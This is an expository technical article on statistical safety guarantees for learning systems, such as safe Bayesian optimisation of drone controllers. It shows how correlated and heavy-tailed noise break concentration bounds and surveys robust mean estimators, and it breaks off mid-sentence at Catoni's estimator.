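# Statistical safety guarantees for learning systems when evaluation noise is correlated or heavy-tailed

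## What does a statistical safety guarantee promise, and what does it assume about noise?

A statistical safety guarantee is a claim that a system, or a whole series of trials of it, stays within a limit with at least a stated probability. Engineers and researchers rely on such claims when they have only noisy measurements of the quantity that matters, such as how hard a drone will swing under a new controller or how often an AI model will fail at a task. From these measurements they compute a range that very probably contains the true value, and they go ahead if every value in the range is acceptable.

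The computation uses concentration inequalities, theorems that limit how far an average of random quantities strays from its expected value. The standard ones assume that the noise in one measurement can't be predicted from the noise in earlier ones, and that extreme values are very rare. Real measurements can violate the first assumption when a disturbance lingers from one trial to the next, and the second when an occasional trial gives an extremely large reading. The computed range can then be too narrow, and the stated probability is no longer justified.

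### A rule for trying new settings

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned a small quadrotor drone's controller by trying one setting after another in real flights. In one experiment, a setting $a$ consisted of a time constant and a damping ratio, which determine how aggressively the drone corrects its position. Each setting has a true constraint value $g(a)$, which must be at least zero. Here $g(a)$ was 0.5 minus the drone's highest angular velocity, in radians per second, during a one-metre change of position. Each flight, or run, gives a measurement of $g(a)$ with added noise.

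Their algorithm, SafeOpt-MC, extends SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015. After each run it computes a lower and an upper confidence bound on the constraint value of every candidate setting, including those the drone has never flown. The safety rule is short: the drone may fly with a setting only if the lower bound is at least zero. If there are several constraints, each lower bound has to pass. The settings that pass, together with an initial set $S_0$ that the engineers already know to be safe, form the safe set before run $n$:

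$$S_n = S_0 \cup \{a : \ell_n^i(a) \ge 0 \text{ for every constraint } i\},$$

where $\ell_n^i(a)$ is the lower bound for constraint $i$. Without $S_0$ the algorithm could not take its first step. A simulation or an expert can often supply a few settings that are safe but perform poorly. From there the algorithm looks at the safe settings that might turn out to be the best, or that might allow the safe set to grow, and tries the one about which it is most uncertain.

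Under assumptions that the rest of this section unpacks, Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{P}\big(g_i(a_n) \ge 0 \text{ for all runs } n \ge 1 \text{ and all constraints } i\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The failure probability $\delta$ covers the entire tuning campaign. If $\delta = 0.05$ and a thousand laboratories each ran a complete campaign with fresh noise, on average at most fifty would ever fly a setting whose true constraint value is negative. The theorem doesn't limit how many violations occur in a failed campaign or how severe they are. The 5 percent is also an average over all possible noise, so a laboratory that has recorded unusual data may face a higher chance of failure.

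The theorem also does not guarantee the outcome of any single flight, because it concerns the true value $g(a)$, and an individual flight shows $g(a)$ plus noise. In the drone experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues set the noise scale for the angular-velocity constraint to 0.1 and reported that typical values of the constraint were below 0.1. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.1, a safe setting with a true value of 0.05 will give a negative reading on about 31 percent of flights. Some of that noise is harmless sensor error, but they also count random disturbances and variation in the starting conditions as noise. When these cause the negative reading, the drone really did turn faster than 0.5 radians per second on that flight. Anyone who needs every flight to stay within the limit has to build that requirement into the definition of $g$, for instance by making $g$ a low percentile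 of the flight outcomes instead of their mean.

### The bound for a mean

The simplest confidence bound concerns one setting, flown $n$ times. Write $\eta_t$ for the noise in run $t$, and let "the past" stand for all earlier settings and noise, together with the setting chosen for run $t$. The noise is conditionally sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \eta_t} \mid \text{past}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2} \quad \text{for every real number } \lambda.$$

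The left side is an exponential moment, which weighs large values of the noise very heavily, so bounding it limits the tails. For normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the two sides are equal. Noise with conditional mean zero that stays between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$ also satisfies the bound.

Let $S_n = \eta_1 + \dots + \eta_n$. To bound the exponential moment of the sum, take the expectation over the last run first, with the past held fixed; this contributes a factor of at most $e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$. Then do the same for the run before it, and so on back to the start. The result is $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda S_n}] \le e^{n\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$. Markov's inequality holds that a nonnegative random quantity exceeds a level $c$ with probability at most its mean divided by $c$. Applied to $e^{\lambda S_n}$ with $\lambda > 0$, it gives

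$$\mathbb{P}(S_n \ge x) \le e^{-\lambda x + n\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $\lambda = x/(n\sigma^2)$, where it equals $e^{-x^2/(2n\sigma^2)}$. The same argument covers $-S_n$. Allow each side a probability of $\delta/2$, solve for $x$ and divide by $n$: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average of the $n$ measurements lies within

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

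of the true value. A safety check needs only the lower side, so $\ln(1/\delta)$ can replace $\ln(2/\delta)$.

With $\sigma = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and ten flights, the one-sided margin is 0.077. A setting passes only if its average reading is at least 0.077, which is demanding when typical true values lie below 0.1. Cutting the failure probability a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 0.0005, multiplies the number of runs needed for the same two-sided width by only about 2.25, because $\delta$ enters through a logarithm. This logarithmic dependence comes directly from the exponential moment.

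### Looking at the data after every run

The bound just derived holds for a single number of runs, fixed before anyone sees the data. But a safe learner checks its bounds after every run and uses them to choose the next setting, so an error in the bounds after any run can lead it to fly the drone at an unsafe setting.

In their linear-controller experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues used bounds of two standard deviations throughout, and they note that a constant multiplier roughly limits the failure probability per iteration only. A normally distributed estimate errs by more than two standard deviations in the dangerous direction with probability 2.3 percent. Over the experiment's thirty runs, these chances could add up to as much as 68 percent. The drone flew no unsafe setting, but that result is little evidence about $\delta$. If evaluations continue without limit, an interval whose width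 shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$ will exclude the truth at some point with probability one. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, by which sums of independent noise with a fixed variance keep returning to heights of order $\sqrt{t \ln\ln t}$, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of $\sqrt{t}$.

The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of confidence sets that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all contain the truth. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that this differs from ordinary intervals because the words "for all $t$" are inside the probability statement. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) shows that this property is equivalent to validity at any stopping time, however the experimenter chooses it.

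A union bound is the crudest way to make the guarantee hold after every run simultaneously. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so one can divide the allowed failure probability $\delta$ among the runs, giving run $t$ the share $\delta/(t(t+1))$, and these shares add up to $\delta$. The half-width for $\sigma = 1$ becomes $\sqrt{2\ln(2t(t+1)/\delta)/t}$. This is wider than necessary because the averages after 100 and after 101 runs are nearly the same number and mostly err together, but the union bound counts their failure probabilities separately.

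Ville's inequality avoids the waste. Consider

$$M_t = \exp\!\big(\lambda S_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\sigma^2 t\big), \qquad M_0 = 1.$$

When the noise is conditionally sub-Gaussian, the expected value of $M_t$ given the past is at most $M_{t-1}$. A process with this property is a supermartingale, and one can picture it as the money of a gambler who plays games that are fair or worse. Ville's inequality, which *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) describes as an extension of Markov's inequality from a single time to an infinite horizon, limits the gambler's best moment:

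$$\mathbb{P}(M_t \ge 1/\delta \text{ for some } t \ge 1) \le \delta.$$

No stopping rule raises the gambler's expected fortune above the initial stake of 1. This includes the rule of stopping as soon as the fortune reaches $1/\delta$, so by Markov's inequality the chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$.

Rearranged, the inequality gives $S_t < \ln(1/\delta)/\lambda + \lambda\sigma^2 t/2$ for all $t$ at once. For any fixed $\lambda$ this limit grows in proportion to $t$, so the interval for the mean never shrinks to zero. To repair that, one averages $M_t$ over many values of $\lambda$, with weights from a normal density. The average is again a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, and Ville's inequality now yields

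$$|S_t| < \sigma\sqrt{(t+\rho)\,\ln\frac{t+\rho}{\rho\,\delta^2}} \quad \text{for all } t \ge 1,$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number $\rho > 0$ determines at which sample size the bound is tightest, and one must choose it in advance. Howard and colleagues also derive a closed form whose half-width for $\sigma = 1$ is $1.7\sqrt{(\ln\ln(2t) + 0.72\ln(10.4/\delta))/t}$; it shrinks at the fastest rate that the law of the iterated logarithm permits. Evaluating the formulas at $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ gives these half-widths:

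| Bound | 100 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| One look, at a number of runs fixed in advance | 0.272 | 0.0272 |
| All times, normal mixture with $\rho = 1$ | 0.327 | 0.0390 |
| All times, closed form of Howard and colleagues | 0.399 | 0.0421 |
| All times, union bound over runs | 0.508 | 0.0665 |

Being able to check the results after every run thus makes the interval 20 to 45 percent wider with the mixture bound at these sample sizes. Howard and colleagues find much the same with a numerically computed bound, whose width stays within a factor of two of that of ordinary large-sample intervals over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

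### Learning about settings not yet tried

A mean bound covers only settings that the drone has already flown many times. To vouch for a new setting, the learner needs a model that ties settings together, and the simplest is linear regression. Describe each setting by a vector $x_t$ of $d$ numbers and suppose that run $t$ yields

$$y_t = x_t^\top\theta^* + \eta_t$$

for an unknown vector $\theta^*$. Textbook confidence regions for $\theta^*$ take the inputs $x_t$ as fixed in advance and the noise as normal. A learner that chooses $x_t$ in the light of earlier measurements breaks the first condition, since its inputs now depend on past noise; *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) develops its bounds to get around this failure.

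Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, gave the form that most later work uses. Let $\hat\theta_t$ be the ridge estimate, that is, least squares with a penalty $\rho\|\theta\|^2$ that keeps the solution stable, and let $V_t = \rho I + \sum_s x_s x_s^\top$, summed over the runs so far. If the noise is conditionally sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$ and $\theta^*$ has length at most $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $t$,

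$$\|\hat\theta_t - \theta^*\|_{V_t} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\det(V_t)^{1/2}\det(\rho I)^{-1/2}}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\rho}\,B,$$

where $\|v\|_{V}^2 = v^\top V v$. The set of all $\theta$ that satisfy the inequality is an ellipsoid around the estimate. It is narrow in directions that the inputs have explored often and wide in the others. Call the right side $r_t$. The lower confidence bound for a setting $x$ is then

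$$x^\top\hat\theta_t - r_t\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x},$$

and the safety rule asks whether this number is at least zero. An unfamiliar setting has a large square root and fails the test unless its estimated value is high.

The proof works like the one for the mean. For each fixed direction, the exponential of the accumulated noise is a supermartingale, because $x_t$ is determined before the noise of run $t$. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues average over directions with normal weights and then stop at the first violation. In one dimension, with $x_t = 1$ in every run, the noise term is exactly the normal mixture bound of the previous section. In $d$ dimensions with inputs of bounded length, the determinant ratio grows slowly enough that $r_t$ increases only like $\sqrt{d\ln t}$.

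To use the ellipsoid, the learner must know $\sigma$ and $B$ beforehand. The data do not supply them, and if either value is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Four kinds of noise

The easiest case is independent noise, where the noise in one run carries no information about the noise in any other. Noise is nearly independent when an operator puts the drone back on its mark before each flight, with a new small placement error each time.

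Conditionally sub-Gaussian noise is more general, and it permits more dependence than people often realize. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that high controller gains amplify measurement noise. Because the learner chooses gains based on earlier results, the spread of the noise in the next flight depends on the past. The bounds above still hold. Suppose the noise in run $t$ is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation $s_t$ determined by earlier runs. The exponential moment of the noise is then $e^{\lambda^2 s_t^2/2}$, and the condition holds as long as $s_t$ never exceeds $\sigma$.

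The conditional mean of the noise, however, must be exactly zero. For small $\lambda$, the exponential moment is approximately $1 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\eta_t \mid \text{past}]$, while the inequality allows it to exceed 1 only by a term of order $\lambda^2$. Since $\lambda$ may be positive or negative, any nonzero conditional mean would violate the inequality for some small $\lambda$. The effect of a nonzero mean is easiest to see in the framework of Howard and colleagues, where the confidence sequence surrounds the average of the conditional means of the measurements. If part of the noise is predictable, it shifts that average. The interval may still be correct for the shifted quantity, but the safety limit applies to the true value.

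Abélès, Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise*, consider the zero-mean condition often unrealistic. Their example is a system that selects advertisements, where noise is everything else that affects whether a user clicks. A user's recent browsing affects several rounds in a row, so a surprising click makes the next one less surprising. They instead assume mixing, meaning that dependence fades at a known rate. Given everything up to $d$ rounds ago, the conditional mean of the noise may differ from zero by at most $\phi_d$, where $\phi_d$ may not increase with $d$. The noise left after subtracting that mean must be sub-Gaussian. Setting every $\phi_d$ to zero recovers the standard case. If a draught in the flight hall carries a fraction $c$ of each run's noise into the next run, and the noise never exceeds $b$ in size, one can take $\phi_d = c^d b$. At $c = 0.5$,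 the predictable part is less than a thousandth of $b$ after ten runs.

Heavy-tailed noise violates the other half of the condition, even when the runs are independent. Suppose the noise is symmetric around zero and exceeds $x$ in size with probability $x^{-3}$ for every $x \ge 1$, as might happen if a tracking camera occasionally loses the drone and reports an impossibly large jump. The variance is 3, and a reading more than five standard deviations out occurs about once in 650 runs, compared with about once in 1.7 million under normal noise. The exponential moment is infinite for every nonzero $\lambda$, so the step through Markov's inequality gives no bound. The analyst has to replace $\sigma$ with a moment bound, a known upper limit on the average of $|\eta_t|^{1+\varepsilon}$ for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, which is a bound on the variance when $\varepsilon = 1$.

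### Where the SafeOpt theorem uses the assumption

The safety proof for SafeOpt-MC is only a few lines long. The algorithm tries only settings from $S_0$, which are safe by assumption, and settings whose lower bound is at least zero. If every true value lies above its lower bound in every run, no unsafe setting can enter the safe set. The only hard part is therefore proving that the confidence bounds hold. For this, Berkenkamp and colleagues cite *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017), which extends the ellipsoid of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues from linear functions to the much richer classes of functions that kernel regression can fit.

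Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem requires noise that is conditionally sub-Gaussian given the past, with a known scale. Their regression formulas come from a model with independent normal noise, but they use that model to help design the algorithm, and the real noise need not follow it. The theorem also requires a known bound on the unknown function's RKHS norm, which limits how irregular the function can be. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports significant safety violations when that bound is wrong.

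Berkenkamp and colleagues mention correlated noise among the readings from one flight, such as tracking error and angular velocity, but leave it out of their analysis. SafeOpt-MC enters these readings into a single regression as separate measurements, and the proof assumes that the noise in each is independent. A gust that disturbs both readings violates this assumption, because once the regression has taken in the first reading, the noise in the second is partly predictable and its conditional mean is no longer zero. For the same reason, the theorem does not cover noise that is correlated from one flight to the next, as when a battery drains or a draught outlasts the landing.

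## How do correlated and heavy-tailed noise break the standard bounds?

A draught that lingers in the flight hall can make the errors of successive flights similar without making any single flight noisier. Averaging then cancels less of the error. The standard margin for a one-sided check, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, shrinks at the rate at which independent errors cancel, which is too fast for correlated ones. Heavy tails can break the bound even when the errors are independent, because much of the true mean can depend on values so rare that a typical set of runs contains none of them.

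### Runs that err together

Suppose the noise in every run has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the noise in any two runs has correlation $\rho$. (From here on $\rho$ stands for a correlation and no longer for a tuning constant.) The variance of the sum of $n$ noise terms is the sum of all $n^2$ covariances between them. Of these, $n$ are variances equal to $\sigma^2$, and the other $n(n-1)$ equal $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

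$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big).$$

The factor in brackets is the variance inflation. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs whose average would have the same variance.

Even a small $\rho$ has a large effect because it is multiplied by $n-1$. With 100 runs, $\sigma = 1$, $\rho = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the inflation is 10.9 and the effective sample size is about 9. The standard margin is 0.372, but the average has a standard deviation of 0.330 instead of 0.1. If the noise is normal and the true value lies just below the safety limit, the average exceeds the limit by at least the margin with probability 13 percent, not the guaranteed maximum of 0.1 percent.

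More runs make this worse, because the margin keeps shrinking while the effective sample size can never exceed $1/\rho = 10$. After 10,000 runs the margin is 0.037 and the standard deviation of the average is still 0.316, so the check wrongly passes the setting 45 percent of the time.

The reason is clearer if we split the noise into an offset shared by all runs, with variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and an individual part with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, which produces the equal correlation above. Averaging divides the variance of the individual part by $n$ but leaves the offset unchanged. A tracking camera mounted at a slight tilt has this effect. The readings do not reveal the offset, and their expected sample variance is $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, slightly less than the true variance. To learn about the offset, the engineer needs measurements with a different offset, such as those from another camera,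 or a limit on its size from outside the data.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) measured the same effect in tests of learning methods. Researchers usually search for good hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, before they train a model. The search takes a lot of computing, so they often do it once and reuse the result for many training runs, and any chance error in the search then affects every run. When up to 100 runs differed only in their random starting weights, their average was about as precise as two independent measurements in the most favourable of five tasks, which corresponds to a correlation near 0.5 in the formula above. Randomizing everything except the search made the average as precise as 2 to 100 independent measurements, depending on the task. This took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours for a hundred separate searches.

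*Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) applies the formula to cross-validation, where the scores come from models trained on overlapping parts of one data set. Repeated tests of an AI model can also share an offset. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the configuration of the computing infrastructure can shift scores on programming tests by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. Averaging even a thousand runs on one configuration doesn't remove this offset, because every run shares it.

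### Noise that carries over and fades

A draught that dies down does less harm than a tilted camera. The usual model is first-order autoregressive noise, $\eta_t = \rho\,\eta_{t-1} + v_t$, where $v_t$ is fresh and independent. Runs that lie $k$ apart have correlation $\rho^k$. There are $n-k$ such pairs, and each appears twice in the sum of covariances, so the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\rho^k\right].$$

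For large $n$, the inflation tends to $1+2(\rho+\rho^2+\dots) = (1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$. For finite $n$, it is smaller by $2\rho(1-\rho^n)/(n(1-\rho)^2)$ (Benhamou, *T-statistic for Autoregressive process*, 2018). *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the general limit, $1+2\sum_k R(k)$, for any correlations $R(k)$ that fade quickly enough.

The table uses the standard margin for $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, with normal noise and a true value just below the limit.

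| Noise | Effective sample size of 100 runs | False "safe", 100 runs | False "safe", 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Autoregressive, $\rho = 0.1$ | 82 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Autoregressive, $\rho = 0.5$ | 34 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Autoregressive, $\rho = 0.9$ | 5.8 | 19% | 20% |
| Equal correlation, $\rho = 0.1$ | 9.2 | 13% | 45% |

Under mild autoregressive correlation, the failure rate stays below the promised $\delta$ of 0.1 percent, because the margin must cover all sub-Gaussian noise and is therefore wider than normal noise requires. Once $\rho$ passes about 0.18, the failure rate exceeds $\delta$, but it levels off as $n$ grows. Multiplying the margin by the square root of the variance inflation, a factor of about 4.4 at $\rho = 0.9$, repairs the check for a fixed number of runs. The wider margin still shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, which it would not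 do if the runs shared an offset.

The engineer needs to know $\rho$ to make that correction. Benhamou shows that positive correlation also biases the sample variance downward, because neighbouring readings stay close together and the sample mean shifts with them. At $\rho = 0.9$, his formula puts the expected sample variance at 84 percent of the true variance for 100 runs and 30 percent for ten. An engineer who estimates $\sigma$ from these readings and then treats them as independent makes the interval too narrow twice, first by underestimating $\sigma$ and then by ignoring the correlation.

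### A bad value that rarely appears

Now let the runs be independent, and suppose a flight scores 0.05 when all goes well and −100 when the drone crashes, which happens once in a thousand flights. The true mean is $0.999 \times 0.05 - 0.001 \times 100 \approx -0.05$, so the setting is unsafe. But the probability of no crash in 100 flights is $0.999^{100}$, or 90 percent. All the readings are then 0.05 and the sample variance is zero, so an interval based on it has zero width and the setting passes the check. It takes about 6,900 flights to see at least one crash with probability 99.9 percent.

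Strictly speaking, this noise is sub-Gaussian, since the readings stay between −100 and 0.05. The guarantee fails when an engineer infers $\sigma$ from the readings. An engineer who knows the range can instead set $\sigma$ to half its width, about 50, but the margin for 100 runs at $\delta = 0.001$ is then 18.6, which excludes this setting and nearly every other from the safe set.

A better estimator can't make up for the missing knowledge, because a perfectly safe setting that reads 0.05 every time would produce the same data. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, use this idea to prove a limit on all estimators. They compare two distributions that both return zero except with a small probability, when one returns $c$ and the other $-c$. Unless the rare value turns up, the two produce identical data, and any estimate must be wrong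 for at least one of them. So for every estimator, some distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ makes the error exceed $\sigma\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ with probability at least $\delta$. When only the variance is known, therefore, no estimator can improve on the standard margin by more than a constant factor.

The ordinary mean doesn't come close to that limit. With only a variance bound, the natural tool is Chebyshev's inequality, which is Markov's inequality applied to the squared error. It guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an error of at most $\sigma/\sqrt{n\delta}$. One might hope that this is merely a crude calculation, but Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, proved that it is nearly exact. For any $\delta$ up to $1/e$, some distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ makes the error of the mean at least

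$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\delta}}\left(1-\frac{e\,\delta}{n}\right)^{(n-1)/2}$$

with probability at least $\delta$. For 100 runs and $\delta = 0.001$, the second factor is 0.999, and the error is 3.16 times $\sigma$. The standard two-sided margin would be 0.39 times $\sigma$.

Noise attains this error if it equals $+316\sigma$ or $-316\sigma$ with a total probability of 1 in 100,000 per run and is zero otherwise. The probability of such a value occurring in 100 runs is about 0.001, and a single one shifts the average by $3.16\sigma$. Under Chebyshev's inequality, making the failure probability 100 times smaller requires 100 times as many runs, compared with only about 2.25 times as many for sub-Gaussian noise.

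Catoni's worst case depends on $n$ and $\delta$, so the result is somewhat less severe for a fixed distribution. If that distribution has finite variance, the sample average becomes approximately normal as $n$ grows. If the kurtosis (the fourth moment divided by the squared variance) is also bounded, Catoni finds roughly normal behaviour as long as $\delta$ stays above about $1/n$. But a guarantee at $\delta = 0.001$ from 100 runs falls outside this range, because $1/n$ is 0.01.

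The sample variance also cannot supply the missing variance bound at high confidence. Even when the mean is known, Catoni's bound on the true variance fails once $\delta$ falls to $(\kappa-1)/n$, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis. For normal noise, which has a kurtosis of 3, the bound from 100 runs fails at 98 percent confidence and above. The crash example has a kurtosis of nearly 1,000, so with 100 runs the bound fails at every confidence level.

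### Why exploration makes both faults worse

All these failure rates are for a setting fixed in advance. A safe learner chooses among many settings and favours those with favourable errors, so bounds that are too narrow fail more often on the settings it chooses. Suppose twenty settings lie just below the limit, and each is measured in 100 runs on a separate day, with a daily offset that gives $\rho = 0.1$. Each setting passes with probability 13 percent, so the chance that at least one passes is 94 percent, compared with 0.2 percent under independent noise. If the learner measures all twenty on the same day, they share one offset, and a favourable offset can admit many unsafe settings at once.

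Choosing the candidate with the highest noisy score tends to overstate its gain, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies this bias in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small test. In the paper's model, each candidate's measured gain contains an error shared by all candidates and an individual one. The shared error doesn't affect which candidate wins, but it remains in the winner's score. If the candidates are equally good, the measured gain of the top scorer among four is too high by an average of 1.03 standard deviations of the individual error, and among sixteen by 1.77. A safety check acts as an acceptance threshold, which adds further bias. If a single candidate is worse than the current version by one standard deviation of the noise, and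 the loop accepts it only when its measured gain is positive, the error in an accepted candidate's score averages 1.53 standard deviations.

Their experiments reused the same test items in every round. The final scores exceeded accuracy on separate items by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Hu and Tang also point out that a significance test's stated error rate holds only for one fixed candidate tested on fresh items, not for a candidate picked as the best of several or tested on reused items.

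Guarding against selection widens the margin more when noise is heavy-tailed. A union bound over $K$ candidates allows each a failure probability of $\delta/K$. In Catoni's example of choosing 10 parameters out of 100, $K$ is about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$. At $\delta = 0.05$, the one-sided sub-Gaussian margin becomes about 3.3 times wider. The Chebyshev margin grows by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, roughly four million.

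Heavy-tailed errors can also make ranking answers by score useless. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyse the common practice of generating $N$ answers with a language model and returning the one that a second model scores highest. They assume that the score is the true quality, which is bounded, plus an independent error. As $N$ grows, the true quality of the chosen answer approaches the maximum if the errors are normal, but falls back to that of an answer picked at random if the errors have much heavier tails, such as Student's $t$. A better answer needs a smaller error to reach the same very high score. Under normal noise, a slightly smaller error is far more probable, so such a score is evidence of high quality. When the tails are heavy, a slightly smaller error is hardly more probable, so the score carries almost no information about quality.

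*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) had already simulated this with up to 65,536 candidates and found that selection achieved practically nothing under an extremely heavy-tailed error. Such failures seem to be less common with real scores. Gui and colleagues examined several domains and scoring models and found few, all in code generation, though they warn against extrapolating to larger $N$ than they tested.

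Errors in a regression model, like noise, can make the selected option look better than it is. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate on the available data, but the option it ranks highest lies where data are sparse, and the actual gain is zero.

### Scale, tails and dependence

When a guarantee fails, an engineer needs to know which assumption was wrong, because the remedies differ. The one-sided margin for 100 runs, with an assumed $\sigma$ of 1 and $\delta = 0.001$, is again a useful example.

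If only the noise scale is wrong, for example because independent normal noise has a standard deviation of 2, the chance of a false "safe" is 3.2 percent however many runs are added. A larger $\sigma$ solves the problem, but it must cover the noisiest setting, not just the average over settings. Gui and colleagues prove that if the error variance is largest among the worst candidates, selection can be worse than a random pick even under normal noise.

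The assumed standard deviation may be exactly right even if the assumed tail shape is wrong. Even then, Catoni's result, applied to this margin, gives a distribution with a failure rate of at least 3.4 percent. A better remedy in this case is an estimator that limits the influence of extreme readings, used in place of the ordinary mean.

A histogram can't show that a dependence assumption is wrong, because each reading can still have the right scale and tails. Plotting the readings in time order may reveal a disturbance such as a draught, but not an offset shared by all of them. A wider margin is enough when estimating the mean of autoregressive runs, but not when a learner chooses settings based on earlier readings. After an unusually high reading, the noise will probably stay high, so a learner that immediately retries that setting picks up much of the same error again. No value of $\sigma$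 corrects this, because the mean of the noise, conditional on past readings, isn't zero. Regret is the performance lost compared with always making the best choice. Under the mixing assumption of Abélès and colleagues, with dependence that fades geometrically, the regret bound matches the standard rate up to a factor of the mixing time, which measures how long the dependence lasts.

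## Which estimators give tight bounds under heavy-tailed noise?

An average gives every reading the same weight, so one extreme reading can shift it by any amount. Truncation, median-of-means and Catoni's estimator each limit how much a single reading can affect the estimate. If the $n$ readings are independent and the analyst knows an upper bound $\sigma^2$ on the variance, all three have errors of order $\sigma\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, which is the best order any estimator can reach. But the constants differ so much that, with a thousand readings, one of the published bounds is wider than Chebyshev's.

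### Truncation

The simplest method caps the readings before averaging them. The analyst picks a centre $c$, which is a guess at the true value made before seeing the data, and a distance $b$. The analyst then replaces any reading farther than $b$ from $c$ with the nearer of $c-b$ and $c+b$. The capped readings are bounded, so their exponential moments are finite, but capping biases the average.

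Suppose the mean squared distance of a reading from $c$ is at most $u^2$. Capping shortens a distance $x$ by $x-b$, which never exceeds $x^2/(4b)$, so the bias is at most $u^2/(4b)$. Bernstein's inequality, which applies to quantities with a known range and variance, limits the random error to $u\sqrt{2L/n} + 2bL/(3n)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $L = \ln(2/\delta)$. A larger $b$ reduces the bias but increases the last term. The best compromise is $b = u\sqrt{3n/(8L)}$, and the total error is then at most

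$$\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\Big)\,u\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the cap lies $7u$ from the centre and the half-width is $0.19u$. The bound loosens when the initial guess $c$ is far from the true value $\mu$, because $u^2 = \sigma^2 + (\mu-c)^2$. An error of $3\sigma$ in the guess increases the half-width from $0.19\sigma$ to about $0.6\sigma$.

Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a trimmed mean that takes its caps from the data instead. It splits the runs into two halves of $h$ runs each, sorts the first half, and sets the caps to cut off a fraction $16\ln(8/\delta)/(3h)$ of those readings at each end. The estimate is the average of the second half after capping. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error is at most $9\sigma\sqrt{\ln(8/\delta)/h}$. For 1,000 runs, the caps cut off almost 10 percent at each end and the bound is $1.2\sigma$, compared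 with $1.0\sigma$ from Chebyshev's inequality for the ordinary mean. Two-thirds of the constant 9 comes from a worst-case estimate of the bias, so the method probably performs better than the theorem guarantees. The estimate can be calculated without knowing $\sigma$, but the width of the interval still depends on it. The trimmed mean also tolerates an adversary who corrupts some of the readings.

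### Median-of-means

Median-of-means divides the runs into $k$ groups of $m = n/k$, averages within each group and takes the median of the averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, a group average lies within $2\sigma/\sqrt{m}$ of the true value with probability at least 3/4. The median can be farther off only if at least half of the groups are. Since the groups are independent, Hoeffding's inequality, a concentration inequality for bounded quantities, limits the probability of that to $e^{-k/8}$. With $k = 8\ln(1/\delta)$, rounded up, the error is at most

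$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

At $\delta = 0.001$ this takes 56 groups, which gives a half-width of $0.47\sigma$ for 1,000 runs (or $0.49\sigma$ with whole groups of 17 runs). Much of the slack comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With the exact binomial probability, 33 groups of 30 runs are enough, and the half-width is $0.37\sigma$.

The method needs $\delta$ to set the number of groups and $\sigma$ only to compute the width. The width is essential to safety because the median may not reflect the rare crashes that make a setting unsafe. In the earlier crash example, a thousand flights contain about one crash, which lowers the mean of only one group, so the median is still 0.05 even though the true mean is −0.05. But $\sigma$ is 3.2, so the half-width is about 1.5, and the setting correctly fails the check.

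### Catoni's estimator

The ordinary mean is the value $y$ at which the deviations $X_i - y$ sum to zero. Catoni's estimator solves the same equation after passing each deviation through a function that grows only logarithmically:

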